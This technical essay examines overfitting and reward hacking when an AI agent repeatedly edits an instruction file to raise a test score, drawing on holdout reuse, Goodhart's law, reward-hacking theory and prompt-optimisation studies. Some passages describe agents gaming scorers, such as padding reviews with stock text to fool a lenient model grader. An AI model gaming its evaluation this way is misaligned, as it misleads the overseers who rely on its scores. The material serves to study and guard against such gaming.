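*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives the bound above for classifiers chosen independently of the test data, and explains that the bound no longer applies once each choice depends on earlier results. In a real loop, the agent writes each version in response to earlier scores, so the later versions have been shaped by the same cases used to test them.

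One way to repair the argument is to count every version that the agent might have written. A suite of 50 cases has 51 possible scores, so there are 51 possible second versions, 51² possible third versions and 51^19 possible twentieth versions. Adding up the error probabilities for all of them raises the error bound to 89 points, which is too loose to be useful, though the actual error may still be small.

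Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that reusing a held-out set can produce a misleading score even when the data contain nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. A simulated analyst picked attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out set was over 63%, although no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% on new data. The analyst had used the held-out set to choose the attributes, so testing on that set could no longer reveal the overfitting.

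Their remedy, the reusable holdout, puts a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the held-out data. For each question, the program compares the results on the training and held-out data. If they are close, it returns the training result, and the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ, it returns the held-out result with random noise added and counts that answer toward a fixed limit. It stops answering when the limit is reached. Because the answers reveal so little about the held-out data, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy result.

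For REVIEW.md, the agent would work freely on its 50 development cases while Thresholdout controlled access to a second, hidden set. With the constants in the proof, however, guaranteeing that 20 answers are accurate to within 10 points at 95% confidence would require more than a million hidden cases, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say these constants aren't meant for direct use, and they used looser settings in their own experiment.

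The Ladder is simpler and closer to a keep-or-revert loop. Blum and Hardt designed it for machine-learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit predictions and watch their position on a public leaderboard. The Ladder releases a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best, so the team can't learn from small fluctuations. With k submissions and n cases, the error of the reported best score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

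Blum and Hardt compared the Ladder with an ordinary leaderboard under a deliberate attack. The attacker submits random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. On an ordinary leaderboard, this drives the reported error well below the true error, by an amount that grows as √(k/n). The Ladder's reported error stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. But Blum and Hardt used 4,000 labels, and *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small.

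Neither the Ladder nor Thresholdout protects cases that the agent can read, such as the 50 in the REVIEW.md suite. To use either method, the team has to keep a separate set of cases that the agent can't read.

### Why reused test sets have done less harm than feared

In practice, competitors reused test sets for years without much damage. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Participants could see their scores on a public test set during each competition, while a private set determined the final ranking. Heavy overfitting to the public set would have made the private scores much lower, but the researchers found few signs of this. Among the best submissions, the effect was typically under one percentage point of accuracy. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI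 Evaluation* (2025) adds that the ranking of image classifiers on the ImageNet benchmark barely changed when researchers tested them on new images.

Blum and Hardt had already suggested an explanation. An analyst who uses the test set only to check whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best is in effect following the Ladder's rule, whatever the leaderboard displays.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a related explanation with coding agents. They proposed that good strategies can be described in a few words, which can't carry many accidental details of the validation set. They had Claude Opus, running in Claude Code, improve machine-learning models on eight datasets, using a validation set for feedback and a separate holdout that the agent never saw. For each of the agent's best models, another agent wrote a short prompt describing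 the strategy, and a fresh agent tried to rebuild the model from this prompt and the training data. With prompts of 32 tokens, the rebuilt models largely matched the original performance.

They also replaced the numerical score with a single bit that told the agent only whether a model was a new best. The agents did at least as well as they had with full scores. This version of the Ladder has a usable guarantee because the agent could receive few possible sequences of feedback. With 5,000 validation cases, 50 submissions and at most seven new bests, the error bound is 2.4 points for the first new best and 4.7 for the seventh. With a hidden set of 50 cases, 20 submissions and at most three new bests, the same formula gives a bound of about 32 points for the third new best. With 1,000 cases, that bound would be about 7 points.

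These results are encouraging for large, hidden validation sets, but the REVIEW.md loop's validation set is neither large nor hidden. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments with separate examples, the smallest validation set had 5,000 examples, while the team has 50 code changes. Roelofs and colleagues set aside one Kaggle competition as an outlier because its public test set had only 90 cases, partly because such small sets give noisy scores. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, 38 of 102 recorded bests scored over 10% better on that data than on the holdout.

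*Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026) reports that agents evolved over long runs showed no decline on held-out tasks, and attributes this to edits that addressed whole classes of failure instead of single cases. A steady held-out score rules out overfitting in which more search makes the agent worse, but the selection score can still overstate accuracy, and often does on small sets. In Hu and Tang's loops, the final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 cases and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

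Bertran and colleagues' reconstruction test could be a quick way to check instruction files. The team could summarise the improved REVIEW.md in a sentence, have a fresh agent write its own version from that sentence without seeing the cases, and score the result. If the new version keeps the gain, the gain probably came from general advice, such as checking every call that can fail. If it doesn't, the file may depend on details like the refund rule. The reconstruction could also fail because the summary was too short to include some useful knowledge, so a person would still have to read the file.

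### Stricter rules for keeping an edit

Several recent methods require stronger evidence before a loop keeps an edit. *SAGE* (2026) considers only the cases where the old and new versions differ. In its simplest form, which weighs gains and losses equally, it calculates how likely a result at least as good would be if each of those cases were a fair coin flip. The first edit to REVIEW.md gained four cases and lost one. The probability of at least four heads in five flips is about 0.19, so the edit fails the usual 5% standard. The edit that raised the score to 80% also fails, because it gained two cases and lost none, and the probability of two heads in two flips is 0.25. To pass, an edit with no losses needs at least five gains, and an edit with one loss needs at least seven.

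*PACE* (2026) uses a betting test instead. The test starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets half its current total on each case where the versions differ, winning if the new version passed. At the 5% level, the loop keeps the edit if the total reaches 20, which takes eight straight wins. This controls the risk of a false acceptance for a single edit, even if the loop checks the total after every case. In experiments with development sets of 20 to 80 cases, between 33% and 53% of the edits kept by a simple keep-if-better rule were false acceptances, compared with none under the betting test. The betting test also found the one real improvement every time, but that edit raised the held-out score by about 57 percentage points, so even 20 cases were enough to detect it. A useful edit that raised the score by five points would be much harder to distinguish from luck.

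Accepting each edit at a 5% error rate also leaves a much higher risk of error over the whole run. If twenty useless edits each have a 5% chance of acceptance, the probability that at least one is accepted is about 0.64. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) therefore divides one error budget among all the edits, but doesn't prove that the combined system is safe when the agent chooses which edits to propose. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) also controls false acceptances across rounds, and reports higher final scores than earlier statistical rules, including PACE.

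Hu and Tang are less optimistic because tests like these assume a single candidate and fresh cases. A loop that picks the best of four candidates and reuses the same cases for 20 rounds breaks both assumptions. In their pre-registered runs, neither of the two stricter rules they had set out to test beat simple keep-if-better over a whole run. Strict rules reject some real improvements along with the false ones, and with few cases, losing those improvements can cancel the benefit. For the REVIEW.md team, more cases would probably help more than a more sophisticated rule.

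### How skill-creator chooses a winner

Anthropic's *Skill Creator*, a tool for writing and testing skills, includes an optimisation loop of this kind. The loop improves a skill's short description, which Claude reads when deciding whether to use the skill. Claude writes 20 realistic queries, about half of which should trigger the skill, and the user reviews them. The tool puts 12 of the queries (60%) in a training split and the other 8 in a test split. It runs every query three times, asks Claude for a better description based on the failures, and scores each new description on both splits. After at most five iterations, it returns the description with the best test score.

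Choosing the description by its test score helps avoid one that overfits the 12 training queries, and running each query three times makes its result more reliable.

The loop still picks the winner by its score on the 8 test queries, so that score is no longer an unbiased estimate. If five descriptions each handled 75% of all possible queries correctly, with independent results, the highest of their test scores would average about 7.3 out of 8, or 91%. Real descriptions resemble each other, so the inflation would usually be smaller. Running each query three times doesn't remove it, because it comes from luck in which 8 queries ended up in the test split. Following the skill's instructions, Claude shows the user the old and new descriptions and reports the scores. The user therefore compares the old description's score with one that the loop selected for being high.

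Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* reports that the tool improved triggering on five of the company's six public document-creation skills. It doesn't give the size of the improvements or say whether Anthropic measured them on queries it hadn't used to choose the descriptions. The announcement also introduces comparator agents, which judge the outputs of two skill versions without knowing which is which. This removes one source of bias, but it doesn't make the sampled tasks any less likely to favor one version by chance.

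A developer's post, *Teaching Agents to Improve Themselves* (March 2026), describes a loop for security audits that rejects any change whose training score exceeds its score on a test split by more than 15 points. The rule caught prompts that contained hints about known vulnerabilities and scored 99.3% in training but 52.1% on the test benchmarks. It works well against such obvious copying, but the loop had only six benchmarks and rotated them between training and test, so after a few cycles none of them was new.

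### Checking REVIEW.md on fresh cases

The team has to score the original and final versions on held-out cases to get an unbiased estimate of the gain. Hu and Tang found that 64 such cases were enough to remove the average bias from a loop's reported gain, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

Suppose the old and new versions of REVIEW.md disagree on 15% of fresh code changes, and the new one scores 10 points higher. With 50 changes, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the team could barely rule out that nothing had improved. With 200 changes, the margin is about 5 points, and the gain is clear. If collecting 200 known defects takes too long, the team can start with the 50 it has and add more as developers find them, without showing the new ones to the agent.

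The fresh cases remain an independent test only while the team reserves them for a final check. If the team sees a disappointing result, restarts the loop and checks the next version on the same 200 changes, those changes start to influence which version it adopts. One or two such checks do little harm with a set of that size, especially if the team tells the agent only whether the version passed. A team that repeats the check every week should keep adding new cases and move the old ones to the development set.

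## What theory says when the score stands in for something else

If the team could test every version of REVIEW.md on an unlimited supply of fresh code changes, luck would no longer affect the score. A result of 80% would mean that the reviewer names 80% of defects. The reviews could still get worse, because the pass rate ignores false alarms.

Take three invented versions of the file, which lead the reviewer to write 2, 5 and 20 comments per review. They find 70%, 80% and 95% of the defects. Each code change contains one defect, so a review that names it has one useful comment, and the rest are useless. Suppose each useless comment costs the team as much, in time and attention, as 0.02 of a found defect is worth. Then

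value per review = share of defects found − 0.02 × useless comments

| Comments per review | Defects found | Useless comments per review | Value per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 1.3 | 0.674 |
| 5 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.716 |
| 20 | 95% | 19.05 | 0.569 |

The score rises with each file, but the value peaks at the middle one. A loop with a target of 95% would keep the 20-comment file, even though it is worth less than the file the team started with. Adding test cases would not fix this, because they would only make the score more precise, and the score measures the wrong quantity.

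Which file is best depends on how much harm a useless comment does. If the harm is below about 0.010, the 20-comment file is the best of the three, and if it is above about 0.034, the team should have kept the original. The pass rates are the same in every case, so the team can't use them to tell which case it is in.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind this: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

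Regressional Goodhart arises when the proxy equals the goal plus something irrelevant. Suppose some reviews describe the defect too vaguely for a developer to act on, but the scorer passes them anyway. The pass rate is then the share of usable reviews plus the share of vague ones, and an instruction file with an unusually high pass rate probably has more of both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for the simplest case, in which the goal X and the irrelevant part Z are independent and normally distributed. On average, a file's lead in value is its lead in score multiplied by Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)). If the two variances are equal, a file that scores 10 points above the average file is worth about 5 points more.

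The gain is smaller than it looks, but a higher score still means a better file on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since anyone who knows the variances can discount the score accordingly. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether it is a case of Goodhart's law, because some error is inevitable whenever two quantities are imperfectly correlated.

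In extremal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal over the usual range but not outside it. With comment counts, for example, going from 2 to 5 makes a review more thorough, but going from 5 to 20 mostly makes it tiresome. According to *Embedded Agency*, this form is harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger. A team that has only seen reviews with 2 to 5 comments has no data on reviews with 20.

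Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. Suppose the team notices that the agent's best reviews cite one of the project's tests, and starts scoring citations. In past reviews, the agent cited tests because it had read the code around the change, and that reading also helped it find defects. If the agent adds "cite a test in every review" to REVIEW.md, it will cite more tests but may not read any more of the surrounding code.

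Adversarial Goodhart requires a person or agent who exploits the measure. Suppose a language model decides whether a review names the defect, and it accepts vague descriptions. An agent that detects this could instruct the reviewer to end every review with a stock paragraph about error handling, boundary values and concurrency. Many reviews would then pass even if the reviewer hadn't understood the change.

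Each kind calls for a different response. The team can discount a regressional gain and limit an extremal one by stopping earlier. It can test a suspected cause by changing it and checking whether the goal itself changes. If the agent is adversarial, the team needs a scorer that the agent can't study.

### When the objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) how bad the outcome can get when an objective is incomplete. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and a robot's objective includes only J of them, where J < L. The person wants more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs. The robot keeps increasing its objective for as long as it can.

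If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute that the objective omits ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot would not have settled, because it could lower that attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes, and improve its objective.

This needn't be a disaster if the minimum is tolerable, so the main theorem adds two conditions. The first is that pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable (formally, the feasible states above any given level of utility form a compact set). Diminishing returns are a typical reason. The second is that at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's utility below any chosen level, whatever optimisation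 method the robot uses.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best state gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below zero, the optimum gives these two about 7.1 each and the others nothing, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell below its starting point. It ended below that point whichever two attributes the objective included.

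For REVIEW.md, the attributes might be defects found, freedom from false alarms, clarity and brevity. They compete for developers' attention, and the pass rate measures only defects found.

### Why an unhackable proxy is so hard to find

Could the team choose a proxy that is incomplete but safe? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define a proxy as unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true value. They compare policies, meaning complete rules for how an agent behaves. With J for the expected total reward of a policy, a proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

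J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

The 5-comment and 20-comment files are such a pair.

Some simplifications are safe. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each room equally. A proxy reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. One that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values twice as much. In this setting, a proxy is unhackable only if the rooms it omits are together worth no more than any single room it includes.

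The requirement becomes much harder to meet once an agent can mix behaviours. Suppose the true values of the three files were 0.60, 0.70 and 0.72, so that the pass rates of 70%, 80% and 95% ranked them correctly. Suppose the team could also pick one of two files at random for each review. An even mixture of the first and last files would score 82.5% and be worth 0.66. The score would rank this mixture above the middle file, which scores 80% but is worth 0.70. To rank every mixture correctly, the gaps between scores have to be proportional to the gaps between values.

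Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the available policies include a continuous region of behaviours, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is the same for every policy, in which case the proxy gives the designer no useful information. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't change this. For a finite set of policies with at least two that behave differently, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, but the designer still has to find it.

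The definition is deliberately strict, and Skalse and colleagues say it may be too strict. A proxy that counts as hackable may never lead to hacking. For example, a proxy for dishwashing counts as hackable if some policy washes no dishes but solves climate change, although no dishwashing robot is likely to find that policy.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition. It considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under an ordinary base policy, and it counts an outcome as hacking only if it is worse than that policy. If the starting REVIEW.md is the base (0.674), the 5-comment file is a success (0.716) and the 20-comment file is hacking (0.569). A file worth 0.69 would be past the peak but would not count as hacking. This definition is closer to what a team would ask before merging the new file, which is whether it is worse than the old one.

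### Rare, extreme errors

The damage also depends on how large the scorer's mistakes can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy U as the true value V plus an error X. It examines what happens when an optimiser raises U while a penalty keeps its behaviour close to a base model's. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

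The answer depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. If the tail is heavy (it thins out more slowly than any exponential curve), a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy score while staying arbitrarily close to the base model and being no more valuable than it. If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the value has no upper limit, loosening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit.

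Suppose the team scored REVIEW.md by the number of problems listed per review, with no maximum. A file that makes one review in a thousand list 50,000 problems would raise the average by about 50 and leave the other 999 reviews unchanged. A check for unusual behaviour in a few typical reviews would probably miss it.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models (models trained to score answers as people would) and found results consistent with light tails. They warn that future reward sources may differ, and that the good outcome depends on an independence assumption that probably fails in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proposes a formal account that drops this assumption. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a similar sum of goal and discrepancy and finds a worse case. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker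 tail than the goal, score and goal are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options.

A pass rate can't exceed 100%, and a bounded score rules out the catastrophic case, which is a good reason to count passed cases instead of listed problems. But a bounded score doesn't prevent ordinary losses, since the 20-comment file is harmful with a score of 95%.

### Curves that rise and then fall

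Gao and colleagues measured how the true value changes as optimisation gets stronger. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for the true value. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's judgements. They then optimised a language model's answers against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

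In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

R is the gain over the original model's average answer. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's original ones. For best-of-n, that divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gain grows at rate α near d = 0, peaks at d = α/(2β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. Larger proxy models and more training data gave better curves.

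The distance grows slowly with n, from 1.4 for 20 answers to 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a fit to existing data. For reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, a different curve fitted best: R(d) = d(α − β log d). Gao and colleagues attribute the loss at large distances mainly to extremal Goodhart. They didn't expect adversarial effects, because their models weren't capable enough, so they advised caution in extrapolating.

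Later studies found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve from reinforcement learning to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse, so the proxy's bias toward long answers wasn't the only cause.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings no more gain and risks a decline. The predicted dependence on M fitted well in experiments with 600 to 300,000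 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers per prompt, though a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. In the simplest form of the law, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

None of these experiments involved a coding agent editing a text file. A loop on REVIEW.md tries perhaps 15 versions, far fewer than the thousands of answers in a best-of-n experiment. But each edit builds on the last, so the file can move further from its starting point than 15 independent attempts would. Changing one sentence can also affect every review. Gao and colleagues warn that KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation methods, since a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour greatly. The agent also reads the failed cases and reasons about what the scorer rewards, which neither best-of-n selection nor their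 reinforcement learning did. A rise followed by a fall is plausible for REVIEW.md, but no one can use these curves to predict where the peak would be.

### Which results are theorems

| Result | Standing | What would have to hold for REVIEW.md |
|---|---|---|
| An omitted attribute ends at its minimum (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell) | Theorem | The agent pushes the pass rate to its limit, and every further gain costs something else |
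| A useful unhackable proxy must match the true ranking (Skalse and colleagues) | Theorem | The available behaviours form a continuous range, as they don't when a loop compares 15 texts |
| Heavy-tailed error can give unlimited score for no extra value (Kwa and colleagues) | Theorem | The score has no practical upper limit |
| True value rises and then falls with distance (Gao and colleagues) | Fitted curve that passed a prediction test | Editing a file resembles selecting or training a model's answers |
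| The 20-comment file is worse than the starting file | Arithmetic on invented numbers | The team's own counts and costs are similar |

Even the theorems are mostly analogies when applied to REVIEW.md. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition on trade-offs probably fails at the start of a run, because a first draft of REVIEW.md can usually be changed so that the reviewer finds more defects without doing worse at anything else. For example, a line explaining the project's rules for handling errors could help the reviewer find more real problems and raise fewer false ones. The trade-offs begin once the agent has made all such improvements.

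### When a proxy serves well enough

All these results allow for a useful proxy. In the example, the loop's first step, from 70% to 80%, improves both the score and the value. A weak search may never get further than that. An agent that has 15 attempts and tends to write sensible advice might not find the harmful files, even though they would score higher.

The proxy may also cover nearly everything the team cares about. For code that handles payments, a missed defect might be so serious that a useless comment subtracts only 0.005 of the value of finding a defect. The three files would then be worth about 0.69, 0.78 and 0.85, and the pass rate would rank them correctly even though it ignores useless comments.

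Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people have usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice, with some care. They still recommend validating an optimised policy before using it, which a team can easily do with a text file. Without a score, a developer would probably judge REVIEW.md from a few memorable reviews, and that impression is an imperfect proxy too. The theoretical results are a much better argument against unlimited optimisation than against using a pass rate to find a few improvements.

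### Testing the remedies on REVIEW.md

**Stopping early.** With a target of 80%, the loop stops at the 5-comment file, which happens to be the best of the three, but with a target of 95% it ends at the worst. The score doesn't indicate where to stop, so the team needs direct evidence of value. For instance, after each edit the loop keeps, developers could read 20 reviews and mark the comments they would act on. The team would stop the loop when the number of marked comments no longer rises.

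Limiting how far the agent may move from the starting file works similarly. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning, the penalty acted like an early stop and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. But an early stop works best when progress comes in small steps. A single edit that tells the reviewer to list every conceivable problem could take REVIEW.md from 70% to 95% at once. The loop would report that it had reached 80%, but it would have skipped the best file.

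**Using several measures.** The team could subtract a penalty for each comment from the share of defects found. With a penalty of 0.02, the files score 0.66, 0.70 and 0.55, so the loop correctly picks the second. With 0.005, they score 0.69, 0.775 and 0.85, and the loop still picks the third, which produces 20 comments. Any penalty between about 0.010 and 0.033 selects the right file, so the team needs only a rough estimate of how much each comment should lower the score.

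The combined score still leaves out how long each comment is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers any incomplete list of attributes, so it applies even with the second measure. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, also considers some forms of the problem unavoidable. The second measure still helps if whatever remains unmeasured matters less than false alarms did.

The team could also use several scorers for the same quality, such as three models that rate usefulness, and count only the lowest rating. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles and pessimistic scoring among the methods that can reduce overoptimisation. They also cite a study whose title includes the claim that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". If all three models overrate long reviews, for example, even the lowest rating will favour the wrong file.

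**Setting hard limits.** A maximum of five comments per review excludes the 20-comment file, however many defects it finds. The team has to choose the limit, but it doesn't have to decide how many useless comments a found defect is worth. Holding the average at the starting value of 2 also excludes the 5-comment file, even though that file is an improvement. The agent then has to find more defects without adding comments. If it finds 80% of them with 2 comments, the value is 0.776, higher than any file in the table. If it can't, the run ends below its target.

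Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute exactly where it was, and the proxy correctly values the attributes it includes, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. Keeping every omitted attribute fixed is difficult because the team can only do so for attributes it has noticed, such as the number of comments.

**Updating the objective.** In another part of their model, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the person replace the objective at regular intervals. Each new objective should include the attributes that currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use. This guarantees improvement near the current state, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources and the changes between updates stay small. The person must also remain able to change the objective or switch the robot off. If a robot might destroy a great deal for a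 tiny gain, the only safe choice in the model is to switch it off immediately.

Gao and colleagues estimated how much it would help to retrain the reward model with fresh human judgements. If reinforcement learning covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, their curve predicts an extra gain of βd log k. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage, which they didn't test, and it leaves regressional error unchanged. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a policy optimised for a proxy repaired with feedback can't do worse on the true reward than a reference policy.

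For REVIEW.md, the team could run the loop until the pass rate reaches 80%, read some of the reviews and notice that each now has five comments. It could then set a new goal of reducing the number of comments while keeping the pass rate at 80% or higher. If the agent cuts the comments to three per review, the value rises from 0.716 to 0.756, although the original score hasn't changed. If the goal were still the pass rate alone, the agent would have no reason to make that edit, and a strict keep-or-revert rule would undo it.

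## Experiments on rewriting instructions to raise a score

Language models can write better instructions when given scored attempts, and much of the gain often holds on new cases. Most of the experiments showing this improved prompts for answering questions or solving maths problems. The results for coding agents' instruction files are less encouraging. Two studies found no clear effect from these files on whether agents solve their tasks. A program that evolved coding rules shortened the code in all eight combinations of agent and model on its main benchmark, but raised the pass rate by a lot in only two.

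### OPRO: new prompts from a list of scores

An early experiment at Google DeepMind showed that a model can improve a prompt after seeing little more than earlier prompts and their scores. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) called the method OPRO, for Optimization by PROmpting, in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*. At each step, the optimising model receives the 20 best instructions so far and their scores, sorted from worst to best, along with three example problems. It then writes eight new instructions. A second model, the scorer, tries each one on the training problems, and the new instructions are added to the list with their scores. A run of 200 steps tests up to 1,600 instructions.

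On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, OPRO scored instructions on about 260 training problems, and the final test used 1,319 others. With PaLM 2-L as the scorer, the popular prompt "Let's think step by step" solved 71.8% of the test problems. OPRO's best instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", solved 80.2%. Yang and colleagues picked the instruction with the highest test accuracy for each pair of models, which slightly inflates this figure. With so many test problems, the inflation can explain only a small part of the eight-point lead.

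Feedback on scores helped the optimiser find better instructions. When it wrote 50 instructions at once, without seeing how any of them scored, none beat the starting instruction, "Let's solve the problem", which solved 60.8% of the test problems. With feedback, it found "Let's do the math!" within a few steps, and that solved 76.3%. The scorer was also very sensitive to wording, so a search over phrasings has a lot to gain. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" solved only 49.4%, although it means almost the same as the popular prompt "Let's think step by step".

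The model that writes the instructions also has to be capable enough. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) repeated the maths experiment with Meta's LLaMA 2 models. OPRO raised the smallest model's score from 24.3% to 29.8%. For the largest model, OPRO's final instruction was "The correlation is present". The model solved 28.0% of the problems with that instruction, compared with 39.4% with "Let's think step by step".

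OPRO shows its optimiser which prompts did badly but gives it little information about why. Yang and colleagues tried adding problems that the model had got wrong with earlier prompts, and the results hardly changed. They concluded that these problems alone don't contain enough information to explain the wrong answers. Later methods also show the optimiser how the model arrived at those answers.

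### GEPA: reading why an attempt failed

GEPA, the prompt-rewriting program mentioned earlier, splits its cases into a feedback set, whose results a model reads, and a validation set, which it uses only to choose between versions. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a loop with five steps:

1. Pick a version from the pool, which at first contains only the starting prompt.
2. Run it on a few feedback cases and save the trace, meaning the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their output. Add any text from the evaluator, such as a compiler error.
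3. Have a model read the prompt, the traces and the scores, work out which instructions caused which results, and write a revised prompt.
4. Run the revised prompt on the same few cases, and discard it unless the score rises.
5. Score each surviving prompt on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the best average score on the validation set.

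Suppose the reviewer in the REVIEW.md example misses a defect in a function that the changed code calls. The score would record only a failure. The trace would show that the reviewer never opened the file containing that function, so the model could add an instruction to follow calls into other files.

GEPA also keeps versions that are best on different cases. Take three versions of REVIEW.md and four validation cases:

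| Version | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | fail | 3 |
| B | pass | fail | fail | pass | 2 |
| C | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 |

GEPA stops building on C, because A passes every case C passes and one more. It keeps B, because no other version passes case 4. A is among the best on three cases and B on two, so GEPA starts its next edit from A with probability 3/5 and from B with probability 2/5. A keep-or-revert loop would always start from A and lose whatever B does right on case 4.

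Agrawal and colleagues tested this choice on four tasks with the model Qwen3 8B. Always editing the top-scoring version raised the average test score by 6.1 points, keeping the top four versions raised it by 5.1, and GEPA's rule raised it by 12.4. This is a good reason to save rejected versions of an instruction file, along with the cases each one passed.

The main experiments covered six tasks: answering questions that need several documents, following detailed instructions, checking claims, protecting private information, and two sets of maths problems. The table gives average scores on test problems that were not used to write or choose the prompts.

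| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 48.9 | |
| MIPROv2 (an earlier prompt optimiser) | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad (another prompt optimiser) | | 59.1 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| GEPA with merging | 52.4 | 66.4 |

GEPA without merging (a step that combines parts of two good versions) beat the starting prompts on all six tasks with both models. This is strong evidence that a model can learn useful instructions from failed attempts. But the scores come without margins of error, and one of the maths sets has only 30 problems, so small differences on it mean little.

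Some scores also fell despite the average gains. On the instruction-following task, GEPA with merging lowered Qwen's test score from 36.9% to 28.2%. GEPA returns the prompt with the best validation score from a pool that included the starting prompt, so the returned prompt must have done at least as well as the starting prompt on the validation set. Agrawal and colleagues blame the timing of the merging step, which they hadn't adjusted for Qwen. With the same model, MIPROv2 ended below the starting prompts on three of the six tasks.

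These searches were also much larger than the one for REVIEW.md, where fifteen attempts with 50 cases each take 750 reviews. With Qwen, GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per task, most of them to score versions on the validation set, and reinforcement learning used 24,000. The invented team therefore shouldn't expect its loop to match GEPA's results.

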